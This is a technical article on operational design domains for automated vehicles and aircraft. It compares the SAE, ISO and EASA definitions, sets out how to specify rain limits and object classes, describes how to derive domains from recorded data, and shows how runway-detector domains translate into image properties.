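# Operational design domains and the assurance of learned perception

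## What an operational design domain is and what it lets a developer claim

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. For a self-driving shuttle, it might be the streets in a mapped city-centre zone, by day or night, at up to 40 km/h, in dry weather or light rain. The term comes from the car industry, and aviation later adopted it. The ODD limits the developer's promise to safe driving on those streets, at those speeds and in that weather. Heyn and colleagues (2022) write in *Setting AI in context* that nobody can guarantee the system's behaviour to any level of safety outside the ODD.

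That limit matters a great deal for learned perception, the part of a system that turns camera, radar or lidar data into a list of objects and their positions. To detect pedestrians, for example, engineers collect images, have people draw boxes around the pedestrians, and adjust the parameters of a neural network until its boxes match the human ones. They use a learned model because nobody can write a full specification of the inputs, meaning a rule that sorts every possible grid of pixels into those that show a pedestrian and those that do not. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the operating domain well, yet the ODD requires them to specify it.

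### The definitions in driving and aviation

Most definitions of an operational design domain (ODD) come from one standard by SAE International, an association of engineers. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) quotes its definition of an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system "or feature thereof" is "specifically designed to function". The definition then lists examples, which are restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The British standards body, BSI, moves that list into a note in its own vocabulary of terms, *Operational design domain (ODD)*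 (2023), which leaves a very short definition.

The words "or feature thereof" matter because one car can have several automated features, each with its own ODD. The phrase "the car's ODD" is therefore imprecise unless the car has only one such feature. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the joint ISO/SAE edition of J3016, gives two examples. A Level 3 feature drives in dense traffic on access-controlled freeways while a person stands ready to take over. A Level 4 feature drives in an urban centre within a geofence, a boundary drawn on a digital map, and needs no person to take over when something goes wrong.

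The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a standard for writing down ODDs, *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually known as ISO 34503. It contains a taxonomy of attributes, each of which is one dimension of the ODD, such as rainfall, with its permitted values. Its scope statement follows SAE in referring to conditions in which a system is designed to function, but where the standard compares the ODD with the real world, it refers to conditions in which the system is designed "to operate safely". These definitions differ because a lane-keeping system may keep steering in fog without being safe there. Anyone comparing two developers' ODDs should find out which sense each developer meant.

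The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the SAE wording almost unchanged but applied it to one part of a system. Its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, 2024) defines the ODD as the conditions in which "a given AI/ML constituent" is designed to function as intended. A constituent is a bounded collection of hardware and software that contains at least one learned model, along with the processing before and after it. EASA calls the conditions for the aircraft system as a whole the operational domain, which is closer to what "ODD" normally means in driving.

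None of these definitions is precise. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) objects that the SAE definition leaves both "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined and never relates the ODD to the wider domain it is part of. Heyn and colleagues add that the SAE definition doesn't explain how to argue that an ODD is complete. Both criticisms seem fair, and they matter in practice because a developer cannot show that a dataset covers a domain without defined boundaries.

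### What changes for a single learned component

A perception model receives arrays of numbers rather than the weather and roads a vehicle encounters, so the ODD's attributes have to change when it applies to the model alone. EASA expects developers to add parameters that would look odd in a description of a whole aircraft, such as a camera's brightness and contrast, or the blur that vibration causes. EASA uses a separate lower-level domain because the system-level description is too coarse to guide the choice of training data.

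EASA also allows the constituent's range for a parameter to be narrower than the system's, to keep the design within conditions where the model performs as required. Exceptionally, the range may be wider, if that improves the model's performance on that parameter. If the range is narrower, something other than the model has to handle the remaining conditions, or the system's own domain has to shrink.

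Cappi and colleagues ran into this problem with a runway detector for landing aircraft. At system level, their domain was a cone of positions and attitudes from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles from the aiming point on the runway, with limits on the angles of approach and on roll, pitch and yaw. An object detector without further support can hardly choose the right runway out of two parallel ones, so they restricted the domain to approaches where the aircraft is in the cone of only one runway. They note that such a restriction must be negotiated with the system's designers. When they restated the domain for the detector, it at first became the infinite set of all images that a landing could produce at an extremely large set of runways. They call this version "unexploitable".

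Aviation has no settled practice for allocating an operational domain to the layers that contain machine learning. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes this step as less well understood than its equivalent in conventional development. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner and Christensen, 2026) finds that EASA has made both domains central to its approach but still gives developers no further guidance on how to define them.

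### The design domain and the world

The ODD describes the conditions that a system is designed for. ISO uses a separate term, target operational domain (TOD), for the real-world conditions that the system may meet. An ODD is specific to one system, but a TOD is tied to a place where many systems may have to operate. The shuttle's TOD includes a July hailstorm, an escaped horse and a street that a film crew has flooded with artificial rain, whether or not its developers thought of them.

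ISO 34503 says within one clause that the TOD will often be a superset of the ODD, that the ODD can generally be expected to be a superset of the TOD, and that either is possible. The first two statements make sense if each uses a different meaning of TOD. If a city draws up its TOD as a requirement, every system that operates there ought to have an ODD that contains it. If the TOD is whatever actually happens in the city, no written ODD will contain it, and ISO concedes that in practice no ODD definition is exhaustive enough. Cappi and colleagues adopt this second meaning, arguing that nobody can specify the TOD.

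An ODD can also only partly overlap with the conditions where the system operates. For example, it may permit tunnels in a city that has none. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits its assessment of test data to conditions that the ODD permits and that occur where the system operates. It treats the frequencies of those conditions as unknown and estimates them from limited observations.

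The ODD and the TOD are kept separate because the developer controls only the ODD. Guidance from the University of York, *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, advises that where a developer cannot demonstrate enough safety within the defined conditions, further restrictions may be needed. This is sound engineering, but it also means that a developer can nearly always make its safety claim true by narrowing the ODD, even to a single dry street at noon, while the TOD stays the same. The developer has claimed nothing about driving in conditions that are inside the TOD but outside the ODD, and in those conditions the system will have to stop, hand over control or not set out.

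### The perception claim as three premises

In a 2026 paper, *EASA Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its function "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". For a perception model, a claim of that kind rests on three premises:

1. The model performs well enough on data from the ODD.
2. The data cover the ODD.
3. The system operates only inside the ODD.

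Developers can measure the first directly, on a finite set of labelled examples. The second carries the result from those examples to the whole domain, and the third carries it from the domain to actual use. A line of probability shows where each one enters:

$$P(\text{error}) = P(\text{in})\,P(\text{error}\mid\text{in}) + P(\text{out})\,P(\text{error}\mid\text{out})$$

Here "in" and "out" mean inside and outside the ODD. The first two premises together keep $P(\text{error}\mid\text{in})$ small, and the third removes the second term by setting $P(\text{out})$ to zero. The argument does not limit the error rate outside the ODD.

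Taken literally, the third premise is too strong for a vehicle outdoors, because rain can start in the middle of a trip. In the York guidance's more realistic version, the developer must show that the vehicle detects when the conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. York's list, which concerns vehicles in general, omits the second premise. EASA includes it for learned models. It treats assessing whether the data are complete (every condition occurs) and representative (conditions occur about as often as they should) as a prerequisite for ensuring performance on unseen data.

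Each premise can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the shuttle from the earlier example uses a camera-based pedestrian detector, and its ODD permits night driving and rain below 2.5 mm/h, the figure ISO uses for light rain.

Suppose first that the recordings include thousands of pedestrians on rainy nights and that the shuttle never leaves its domain, but the detector misses too many people in dark coats. The first premise is then false. This failure is the easiest of the three to notice because it appears in the test results. The developer can retrain the model or stop driving the shuttle on rainy nights.

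Suppose the test results are excellent and the shuttle stays within its limits, but the recording crew never went out on a rainy night. The second premise is then false, and the test scores won't show this. Say the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in the recorded conditions and 30% on rainy nights, and 2% of the pedestrians the shuttle meets are out on rainy nights. The test report gives a miss rate of 1%. The true rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 1.6%, and about 38% of the misses happen on rainy nights, which the ODD expressly permits.

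In the third failure, the detector is good and the data are thorough up to the rain limit of 2.5 mm/h. A cloudburst brings 6 mm/h, but the shuttle keeps driving because its weather feed is ten minutes old. It has missed an ODD exit, which occurred when the rain passed the limit. The numbers in the developer's report are still correct, but they don't apply to the conditions in which the shuttle is now driving.

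### Permitted, familiar and correct inputs

Dario and colleagues distinguish three sets of inputs that people often describe as "inside the domain". The first contains the inputs that comply with the ODD. The second contains the inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data; all others are out-of-distribution. The third is the model scope, the set of inputs on which a particular trained model is correct. Rewriting the ODD document changes the first set, collecting different data changes the second, and retraining changes the third even if the document and the data stay the same. The model scope is the only set that nobody can check directly in operation, because that would require knowing the right answer, which the model is there to provide.

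These sets differ in six ways. In the examples below, the shuttle's training recordings contain dry nights and every kind of daytime weather except snow. They include daytime downpours heavier than the ODD permits, but no rain or snow at night.

| Inside the ODD | Like the training data | Model correct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | On a dry night a pedestrian steps out between parked vans, a common scene in the recordings, and the detector misses them. |
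| Yes | No | Yes | On a night of light rain the detector finds a pedestrian under a street lamp. |
| Yes | No | No | On the same night headlights glare off the wet asphalt and the detector misses a pedestrian. |
| No | Yes | Yes | In a daytime downpour the detector finds a pedestrian close to the shuttle. |
| No | Yes | No | In the same downpour it misses one farther off. |
| No | No | Yes | In the first snow of the year a pedestrian stands out against the white and the detector finds them. |

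Correct detections in snow or in a downpour add nothing to the developer's claim. Dario and colleagues leave such cases out of their diagram of the three sets because they reason that nobody should give the model those inputs. The omission is sensible as bookkeeping, but people who run the fleet and have watched the shuttle cope with ten snowfalls may trust it in the eleventh, on evidence that nobody has examined.

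The same diagram places the training distribution wholly inside the ODD, because developers are supposed to collect data to fit a domain they have already specified. The paper's experiment shows how far practice can depart from this. It used LARD, an open dataset of runway images, and the landing cone of Cappi and colleagues. Of 12,212 synthetic training images, only 7,868 (about 64%) lay inside the cone, and the researchers discarded the rest before training a small object detector.

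They then tested the detector on 2,212 synthetic runway images that it had not been trained on. It made an error on about 20% of them, by a strict standard for how closely its box had to match the true one. They do not compare error rates inside and outside the cone, but their figures make this possible. Roughly a fifth of the test images lay outside the cone, and the error rate was about 22% there against just under 20% inside. Compliance with the declared geometry therefore barely predicted whether the model was right. The comparison is limited because the images outside the cone were still clear synthetic views of runways and the check covered only the aircraft's position and attitude.

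Degrading the images made far more difference. The share of images with errors rose to 29% with heavy artificial fog, which their ODD rules out, and to 82% with heavy random noise of the kind a faulty camera might produce. Their ODD sets conditions on runway markings, aircraft position, runway visibility and weather, but not on sensor noise.

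## Writing down the operating conditions and object classes

An ODD can limit a claim only through the attributes it includes, so leaving one out, such as sensor noise in the runway example, matters from the first draft. To write an ODD, a developer chooses attributes, sets a range for each, forbids dangerous combinations, lists the objects the system must recognise, and decides how to treat conditions that the document doesn't mention. ISO 34503 provides a starting vocabulary for road vehicles.

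### Choosing attributes from the ISO hierarchy

ISO sorts operating conditions into three branches. Scenery elements stay in one place and include zones, road types, lanes, signs, junctions, tunnels and roadworks. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery even though their state changes. Environmental conditions are temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles such as fog and smoke, light, and connectivity, which means the vehicle's radio links and satellite positioning. Dynamic elements are the surrounding traffic and the vehicle itself.

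*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) instead uses six layers from the PEGASUS project, with separate layers for temporary changes, such as roadworks, and for digital information. Either scheme works as a checklist, but the level of detail matters more than the choice of scheme. ISO leaves that level to the author, but an author who names a general attribute also accepts everything the standard lists beneath it, so a short ODD often covers a broad range of conditions. For example, "Rainfall: permitted" includes rain at 80 mm/h. A 2022 draft of the standard gives the example of a system that can handle only light rain, and requires its ODD to go down to that level of detail.

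ISO still lists the first edition of the standard, from August 2023, as the published one. Its taxonomy grew out of a British specification, Khastgir's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). The successor to that specification, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), is a guide to applying the ISO standard and omits the content that the standard superseded. A new ODD should cite the ISO standard, but the 2020 text is still worth reading for its worked examples.

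### Turning "light rain" into a measurable range

Khastgir suggests classes for rain: light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, and two more above that. The specification also requires the author to state the time and the area over which the intensity applies. Suppose that 20 seconds of rain fall at 30 mm/h in an otherwise dry ten minutes. The ten-minute average is 1 mm/h, which is light, but the average over the minute that contains the burst is 10 mm/h, which is heavy. If an ODD permits "light rain" without giving an averaging time, readers can disagree about whether it permits this burst.

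Averaging over an area causes the same problem. A weather radar averages rainfall over a square that may be kilometres wide, and the rain at the car's position can be much heavier. Drop size also matters. An example in a concept paper from ASAM, an association that writes standards for automotive development tools, defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm/h with drops over 1 mm. Its threshold differs from Khastgir's, so two developers who both write "heavy rain" may mean different things.

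Some attributes have to be measured by a different quantity for each sensor. Khastgir grades snow by how far a person can see through it, and notes that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. Most automotive lidars use infrared, so a visibility limit cannot be applied to them without further work.

Even a well-measured rainfall limit may be wrong for a particular detector. The 2.5 mm/h boundary comes from a weather classification, and a detector may start to miss pedestrians at 1 mm/h or at 6 mm/h. A developer who adopts the boundary has to test the detector up to it and lower the limit if the results are poor. The developer also has to restate the limit as image properties for the detector.

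The specification's own examples contain mistakes that are easy to make. One describes an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. Its checklist permits snow and standing water in "small depths only", without giving a depth, and the text version of the same ODD permits both without limit. Another example permits curves with a radius below "1/500 m", which is 2 millimetres. The intended limit was presumably a radius of at least 500 metres. A human reader corrects this without noticing, but software that took it literally would reject every bend on a real road.

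### Forbidding combinations

A checklist with one row per attribute cannot express a rule that combines two attributes. Khastgir's example is a system that may use motorways only when it is not raining. The text format handles this with a line headed "Exceptions". ISO's 2022 draft has a milder rule that lowers the maximum speed from 70 km/h to 40 km/h in rain. The draft also allows time limits, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

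The table below is a short ODD for an imaginary urban robotaxi. Its figures are illustrative, and a real developer would replace them with limits that tests support.

| Branch | Attribute | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | Mapped streets inside a 30 km² geofence |
| Scenery | Roads | Speed limit up to 50 km/h; no tunnels or level crossings |
| Scenery | Surface | Asphalt or concrete, dry or wet; standing water up to 1 cm deep; no ice or snow |
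| Environment | Rain | Below 2.5 mm/h, averaged over one minute by a sensor on the roof |
| Environment | Fog and smoke | Visibility of at least 300 m |
| Environment | Light | Day or twilight; at night, only streets with working lamps |
| Environment | Wind | Gusts up to 15 m/s |
| Dynamic | Own speed | Up to 50 km/h |
| Dynamic | People | Anyone on foot, on a cycle or scooter, or in a wheelchair, whatever they wear or carry |
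| Dynamic | Vehicles | Cars, vans, lorries, buses, motorcycles and emergency vehicles, moving or stationary, in any position |
| Dynamic | Other objects | Animals, and any solid object in the lane more than 15 cm high |

Two rules cover combinations of conditions. In rain, the maximum speed falls to 35 km/h. The table permits a wet road and a low sun separately, but on a wet road the car may not drive towards a sun less than 10° above the horizon, because the glare could hide a pedestrian. Under this second rule, the car can leave its ODD just by turning a corner, so the route planner has to apply the rule as well.

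A last line sets the default: conditions that the ODD does not list are outside it.

### Making the ODD machine-readable

People can read that table, but engineers also need software to check whether a test scenario or a recorded drive lies inside the ODD. OpenODD provides a standard data model and file formats for this purpose. ASAM (2025) lists version 1.0.0, released on 3 April 2025, as current. An author can write the ODD in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), in a spreadsheet, or in the language that ASAM's scenario standard uses, and can translate it between these formats. ASAM's *Current enrollments* describes the whole family of standards as in maintenance mode with constant small changes, so a developer should record the version number with the ODD.

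The format is already in industrial use. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Volkswagen engineer Andreas Richter outlined its implementation at the group's affiliate MOIA America in 2026.

The earlier concept paper explains the idea through a database query. The ODD is a condition that returns true or false for every possible situation, and the situations that return true are inside. This forces the author to settle borderline cases, since the answer can never be "probably". One of the draft syntaxes in the paper would express the robotaxi's rain class like this:

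`DETERMINE light_rain WHEN (rain_rate > 0mm/hr) AND (rain_rate < 2.5mm/hr)`

A separate statement would then mark that class as suitable. The draft keywords were only proposals, so nobody should copy this line into a 1.0.0 file.

### Conditions the document does not mention

The robotaxi's table has no row for hail. ASAM's concept paper offers two defaults for conditions that an ODD doesn't mention. Permissive mode allows everything the ODD does not exclude, so a blank ODD permits every condition in the taxonomy. Restrictive mode allows only what the ODD includes, so a blank ODD permits nothing.

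Restrictive mode is better for a safety claim because forgetting a row narrows the claim instead of widening it. In permissive mode, if the robotaxi's developer forgot to list hail, they would be claiming that the car drives safely in it. In restrictive mode, the car leaves its ODD when hail starts, but it will keep driving if it cannot detect the hail.

The ISO rule about general attributes still applies in restrictive mode. If the table had listed only "rain", even the heaviest downpour would be inside the operational design domain.

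Neither default can be taken literally. Every real street has some property that no ODD mentions, such as the smell of a bakery, and a car that treated all such properties as forbidden could never drive. ASAM therefore asks for completeness only relative to a chosen taxonomy. The author has to place every attribute in the taxonomy inside or outside the ODD, while accepting that the taxonomy can never be exhaustive. Khastgir names hail as an optional attribute, so an author who includes it in the taxonomy has to specify whether the ODD covers it. If a film crew fills a street with foam, the ODD has no entry for it that a car could act on, and other methods are needed to find conditions that nobody listed.

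### Why object classes are harder to close than weather ranges

A single limit on rain intensity places every possible value inside or outside the operational design domain, including values nobody has ever recorded, but object classes have to be listed by name, and no list covers everything that can turn up in a street. The standards give little help with writing this list. Khastgir requires the types of road user to include animals and vulnerable road users (people without the protection of a vehicle body, such as pedestrians and cyclists), but these categories are far too coarse for the people who label the training images.

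A person in a dinosaur costume belongs to a listed class but doesn't look like its other members. The same is true of a lorry on its side, with its roof or axles facing the camera. The robotaxi's ODD covers both with the words "whatever they wear or carry" and "in any position", but the detector still needs examples of them. A mattress in the road belongs to no familiar class. Adding a class called "other" would make the list formally complete, but nobody can collect a representative sample of it.

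Narrowing the ODD works for weather but mostly fails for objects. The developer can exclude rain above 2.5 mm/h and keep the cars in the depot when it rains harder than that, but people in costume can still appear on the street even if the ODD excludes them. The car also has a separate sensor for rain, but it may have only its perception system to detect an unlisted object ahead. Excluding an object makes sense only where something else keeps it away, as traffic law does with pedestrians on motorways.

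What the car must do about each object is a useful starting point for choosing the classes. Shinde and colleagues point out that ODDs describe where a system may operate without specifying what it must do there, and they list 21 behaviours to fill that gap, including responses to emergency vehicles and to pedestrians at crossings. Such a list also determines how finely to divide the classes. The detector has to distinguish an ambulance from a delivery van because the car must give way to the ambulance, but it may not need to distinguish the van from a motorhome.

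The same reasoning applies to the robotaxi's last row. The car must not hit a solid object in its lane, whatever the object is, and a lidar can measure that something is 40 cm high without classifying it. Measuring objects this way improves on a list of names, but it doesn't replace recognition, because a car that treats a person in costume as an unnamed obstacle may not predict that the person will step into the road.

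### Deriving the ODD from recorded data

So far an expert has chosen every limit. That works well when people understand the system and its surroundings, but the links between attributes are hard to write down in advance. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) start instead from recorded conditions and draw the boundary around them.

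Each recorded condition is a point $x_i$ whose coordinates are attribute values, such as rain intensity and speed. Around each point the method places a kernel, a smooth bump that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance:

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets the width of the bump in each attribute. The method calculates the widths from the distances between neighbouring records. Points in dense areas get bumps wide enough to bridge the usual gaps, while isolated points get narrow ones. The method first merges near-identical records, so that repeated records of a car waiting at a red light for ten minutes do not distort the widths.

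It then combines the local values into one membership value:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

Suppose a new condition gets local values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 from three records. Its membership is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.84. With a threshold of 0.8, the condition is inside the ODD, although no single record would have been enough to include it.

The developer holds back some of the records and uses them to set the threshold so that, for example, at most 10% of future records should fall below it. This guarantee assumes that future records come from the same source. It limits how often the method wrongly excludes a condition, but not how often it wrongly includes one. If the developer also has records known to be outside the ODD, the method shrinks the nearby bumps until the membership at those points is below a chosen limit.

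The researchers tested the kernel method on artificial domains whose true boundaries they knew, with 1,000 recorded points in each. On four two-dimensional shapes, its score for ranking inside points above outside ones (maximum 1) was within about 0.015 of the best rival's. On shapes with dents or separate parts, it did far better than the convex hull, which is the smallest region without dents that contains all the points. On a banana-shaped domain, the overlap with the true region (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 0.775 for the kernel method and 0.338 for the hull. The Gaussian mixture, a standard statistical model, outscored the kernel method on all four shapes and on a fifth, five-dimensional domain. The researchers do not claim better accuracy, but argue that their method suits certification because the same data always give the same boundary, whatever order the records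 arrive in.

In the five-dimensional domain, the method with a threshold of 0.5 wrongly accepted 86% of the test points outside the true region. This happens because the combination formula lets many small contributions add up to a high membership. A hundred distant records that contribute 0.05 each give a membership of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99. Calibrating the threshold on held-back records largely fixes this. In a separate test on two of the flat shapes and the five-dimensional domain, calibrated thresholds excluded at least 93.6% of outside points. However, the robotaxi's table already has more than five attributes, and some of them are not numbers. The method assumes continuous parameters, and there is no natural distance between a cyclist and a horse, so it cannot produce a list of object classes.

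The aviation test used the vertical-advice and horizontal-advice components of a collision-avoidance system. Both take a short list of numbers as input, such as the height difference between two aircraft, which makes them easier cases than a component that processes camera images. The researchers had 622,110 recorded states for the vertical component and 385,925 for the horizontal one, and compared the derived domains with ODDs from earlier work.

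Precision, the share of accepted test points that were inside the known domain, stayed above 99% at every threshold, compared with 79% and 74% for accepting every test point. But at the calibrated threshold, the method excluded 41% of the test points inside the known vertical domain and 54% of those inside the horizontal one. Christensen and colleagues explain that the recorded states do not cover large parts of the known domains. They placed half of the test points close to recorded states, so the method probably excluded a larger share of the domains as a whole.

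In another test, the researchers removed the region where two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in height and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of held-out points from that region. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when it was given records marking the region as forbidden.

### Whether a data-derived domain is covered by construction

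If the developer derives the ODD from the recorded data, the perception claim's second premise, that the data cover the ODD, seems to hold automatically. This reasoning has some merit, because an ODD derived from the shuttle's recordings would probably leave out rainy nights, which its crew never recorded. The developer would then have a visible restriction instead of a hidden gap in the data, and the shuttle would have to stay in the depot on those nights.

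The coverage can be very thin, though. Each bump equals 1 at its own centre, so every record that the method keeps is inside the ODD, whatever the threshold. A single recording at dusk in freezing fog is enough to include that condition, but far too little to estimate how often the detector misses pedestrians there. The coverage is also limited to recorded attributes. If the log contains rain and time of day but not the state of the road surface, the method cannot detect that every night-time recording was made on dry asphalt. Finally, the argument holds only if the same data define the ODD and train the model. If the boundary is drawn around a fleet's driving logs, the training images may not cover it.

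Christensen and colleagues concede that their boundary shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the crew drove for weeks in low sun, the derived ODD would include low sun even if the detector performed badly throughout. An expert can forbid black ice without having recorded any, whereas the method excludes it only for lack of data and would include it if the crew carelessly drove on it for a winter. The researchers have not tested the method when conditions change between development and operation, or when records are wrongly labelled as inside or outside the ODD.

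They present the method as a support for expert drafting, which looks like its best use. A developer can compare the derived region with the expert's ODD and examine where they differ. If the expert permits conditions that nobody has recorded, such as the shuttle's rainy nights, the developer needs more data or a narrower ODD. If the recordings contain conditions that the expert forbids, such as the shuttle's daytime downpours, the developer needs to check whether the crew drove in them by mistake or the expert set the limit too low.

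## Translating operating conditions into properties of images

An ODD's attributes are operating conditions such as rainfall and speed, whether an expert writes the ODD or an algorithm derives it from records. A camera-based detector receives only pixels, and nobody has a rule that turns "light rain at dusk" into a set of images. The same rain looks different through another camera, on another road surface, or with the sun ahead of the car instead of behind it. Inferring the conditions from an image is also ambiguous, since a dark image can come from night, a tunnel or a bad exposure setting.

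Engineers face this problem as soon as they have to order data. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners. One recalled an agreement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another said that a requirement for images containing a road leaves unclear what properties the road should have. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), another interview study, also found that breaking requirements down to data and annotations can be very difficult.

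One response is to write an image-level ODD, which restates the ODD as properties of the sensor input, such as brightness or the size and position of an object in the image. Cappi and colleagues did this for their runway detector, and it worked much better for geometry than for weather.

### From the landing cone to pixels

The system-level domain, called the landing cone, limits six parameters. Distances and path angles are measured relative to the aiming point, which is on the runway 300 metres past the threshold (the line where the landing area begins).

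| Parameter | Range | Main effect in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | Size and proportions of the runway |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° | Foreshortening of the runway |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | Sideways position and slant |
| Yaw, relative to the runway's heading | −10° to 10° | Sideways position |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | Height in the image |
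| Roll | −10° to 10° | Tilt |

Standard camera geometry turns these ranges into pixels in two steps. The extrinsic step expresses a runway corner $X$ in coordinates centred on the camera, using the camera's position $C$ and a rotation matrix $R$ built from yaw, pitch and roll. The intrinsic step projects the result onto the image, using the focal length $f$ in pixels and the image centre $(c_x, c_y)$:

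$$(X_c, Y_c, Z_c)^{\top} = R\,(X - C), \qquad u = c_x + f\,\frac{X_c}{Z_c}, \qquad v = c_y + f\,\frac{Y_c}{Z_c}$$

A typical scenario file in *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) specifies a camera with a 60° field of view and an image 1,024 pixels wide, which gives a focal length of 512 / tan 30°, or about 887 pixels. If an aircraft flies straight and level on a 3° path towards a runway 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long, the runway is about 8 pixels wide and 18 high in the image at 3 nautical miles. At half a nautical mile, it is about 64 pixels wide and 57 high.

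The angles limit where the runway can appear in the image. Yaw and lateral angle together put the aiming point at most 14° to the side, or 221 pixels from the centre. Before any roll, pitch and vertical angle keep it between about 90 pixels above the centre and 60 below. Software can check these properties on any labelled image, which makes the "infinite set of all images" from the first version of the detector's domain much more manageable.

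The calculation also shows a conflict that is hard to see in the written ODD. Cappi and colleagues require the whole runway to be visible, but their cone extends to 0.08 nautical miles (148 metres) from the aiming point. An aircraft that close has already crossed the threshold, so the near corners of the runway are behind the camera. The two conditions cannot both hold in about the last 150 metres of the cone. Bougacha and colleagues, who revised the domain for a second version of the dataset, end it 280 metres before the threshold.

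Weather has no equivalent of the projection matrices. Cappi and colleagues suggest translating it into ranges of contrast and brightness, with distributions that may differ between, say, Toulouse and Montreal. They give no figures and acknowledge that their only usable system-level constraints came from the landing geometry.

### Four classes of visual concept

Position and size describe where a runway may appear, but not what makes it a runway. To identify that, Cappi and colleagues asked which features a person relies on to recognize one. They call these features concepts, and sorted them by how much a detection should depend on them.

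| Class | Role in the detection | Examples for a runway |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | If one is absent, the object is not a runway | Four-sided shape, clear border, main markings |
| Secondary | Supports the decision, but may be absent | Control tower, taxiways, tyre marks |
| Tertiary | Should make no difference | Colour of the vegetation, mountains, nearby buildings |
| Quaternary | If present, the object is something else | Cars or a central divider, which indicate a motorway |

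The developer can test a detector against these classes. Explainability methods estimate which parts of an image influenced a detection. If they show that the detector relies on the grass beside the runway, the developer has found a bias to remove by changing the training data or retraining. If it relies on tyre marks, it is using a cue that people also use, but it must still work on a runway that has none. The developer compiles the quaternary list from the detector's false alarms. Cappi and colleagues proposed this procedure but did not try it on a trained model.

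The definition of a primary concept is too strict for distant runways. When the whole runway is 8 pixels wide, the number painted on it is unreadable, but the image still shows a runway. Cappi and colleagues suggest relying on shape and the larger markings at long range, and on the number and the "piano" (the stripes just past the threshold) close up. A usable image-level ODD therefore needs different concept lists for different distances, but they do not say at what distances to switch lists.

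### How the domain shrank

Cappi and colleagues first defined the domain by the approach cone alone. They then limited it to runways with a piano (the threshold stripes), to approaches where the aircraft is in the cone of only one runway, and to runways that are fully visible. Finally, they limited it to clear daylight without clouds or precipitation.

The restriction to a single relevant runway came from the detector's trouble with parallel runways. The restriction to fully visible runways is connected with the labels. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the dataset, describes each runway by the pixel positions of its four corners. The paper notes that this description becomes unstable when something hides part of the runway, and that requiring full visibility avoids the problem.

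The restriction to clear daylight came from the image generator, Google Earth Studio, which could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. Cappi and colleagues judged these limits not to be critical and included them in the system-level ODD. They used the tool, which renders views of satellite imagery from any chosen position, because labelling enough real images by hand would have cost too much. They recorded the geographic coordinates of each runway's corners once, then used the projection to label every image automatically. This produced 14,433 training images of 32 runways at 16 airports, and 2,221 synthetic test images of 79 other runways. Only 103 images, all in the test set, came from real landings.

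Writing the restriction down was right, because the ODD would otherwise have permitted night landings with no night images to support them. A fair-weather landing aid could still be useful. Ducoffe and colleagues cite findings that most accidents to non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing in good weather.

But the restriction makes the claim that the data cover the ODD easier to satisfy without adding any images, and it is unrelated to the conditions the aircraft will meet. A flight that departs in clear daylight can arrive under cloud or after sunset, and another part of the system then has to detect the change and take over. Practitioners interviewed by Heyn, Knauss and colleagues also said that the design domain depends on the available data, and the study lists this as a separate challenge. A developer who narrows an ODD for this reason should record the reason next to the limit,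 so that later readers can tell whether the limit reflects a missing tool or a known weakness of the detector.

That record matters because tools change. Cappi and colleagues later connected their generator to Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can vary weather and lighting, and wrote that this made the daylight restriction obsolete. Two years later, Bougacha and colleagues added a second flight simulator, X-Plane, and released about 110,000 images from five sources. They kept the fair-weather restriction because some sources cannot produce night or bad weather and they wanted to compare all five. They plan to vary the weather in later datasets.

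They did drop the focus on single-runway airports, noting that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) goes further, with a training set of 6,730 real images from 230 approaches to 95 airports, by day and night and in varied weather. The images show 1.49 runways on average and up to four, often with corners cut off, and some were taken up to a kilometre past the threshold. The labels mark the runway's lines as well as its corners, and record which of them are visible. Runway detection therefore does not inherently require one visible runway in daylight. However, the dataset is proprietary, and including night images in it does not show that a detector works at night.

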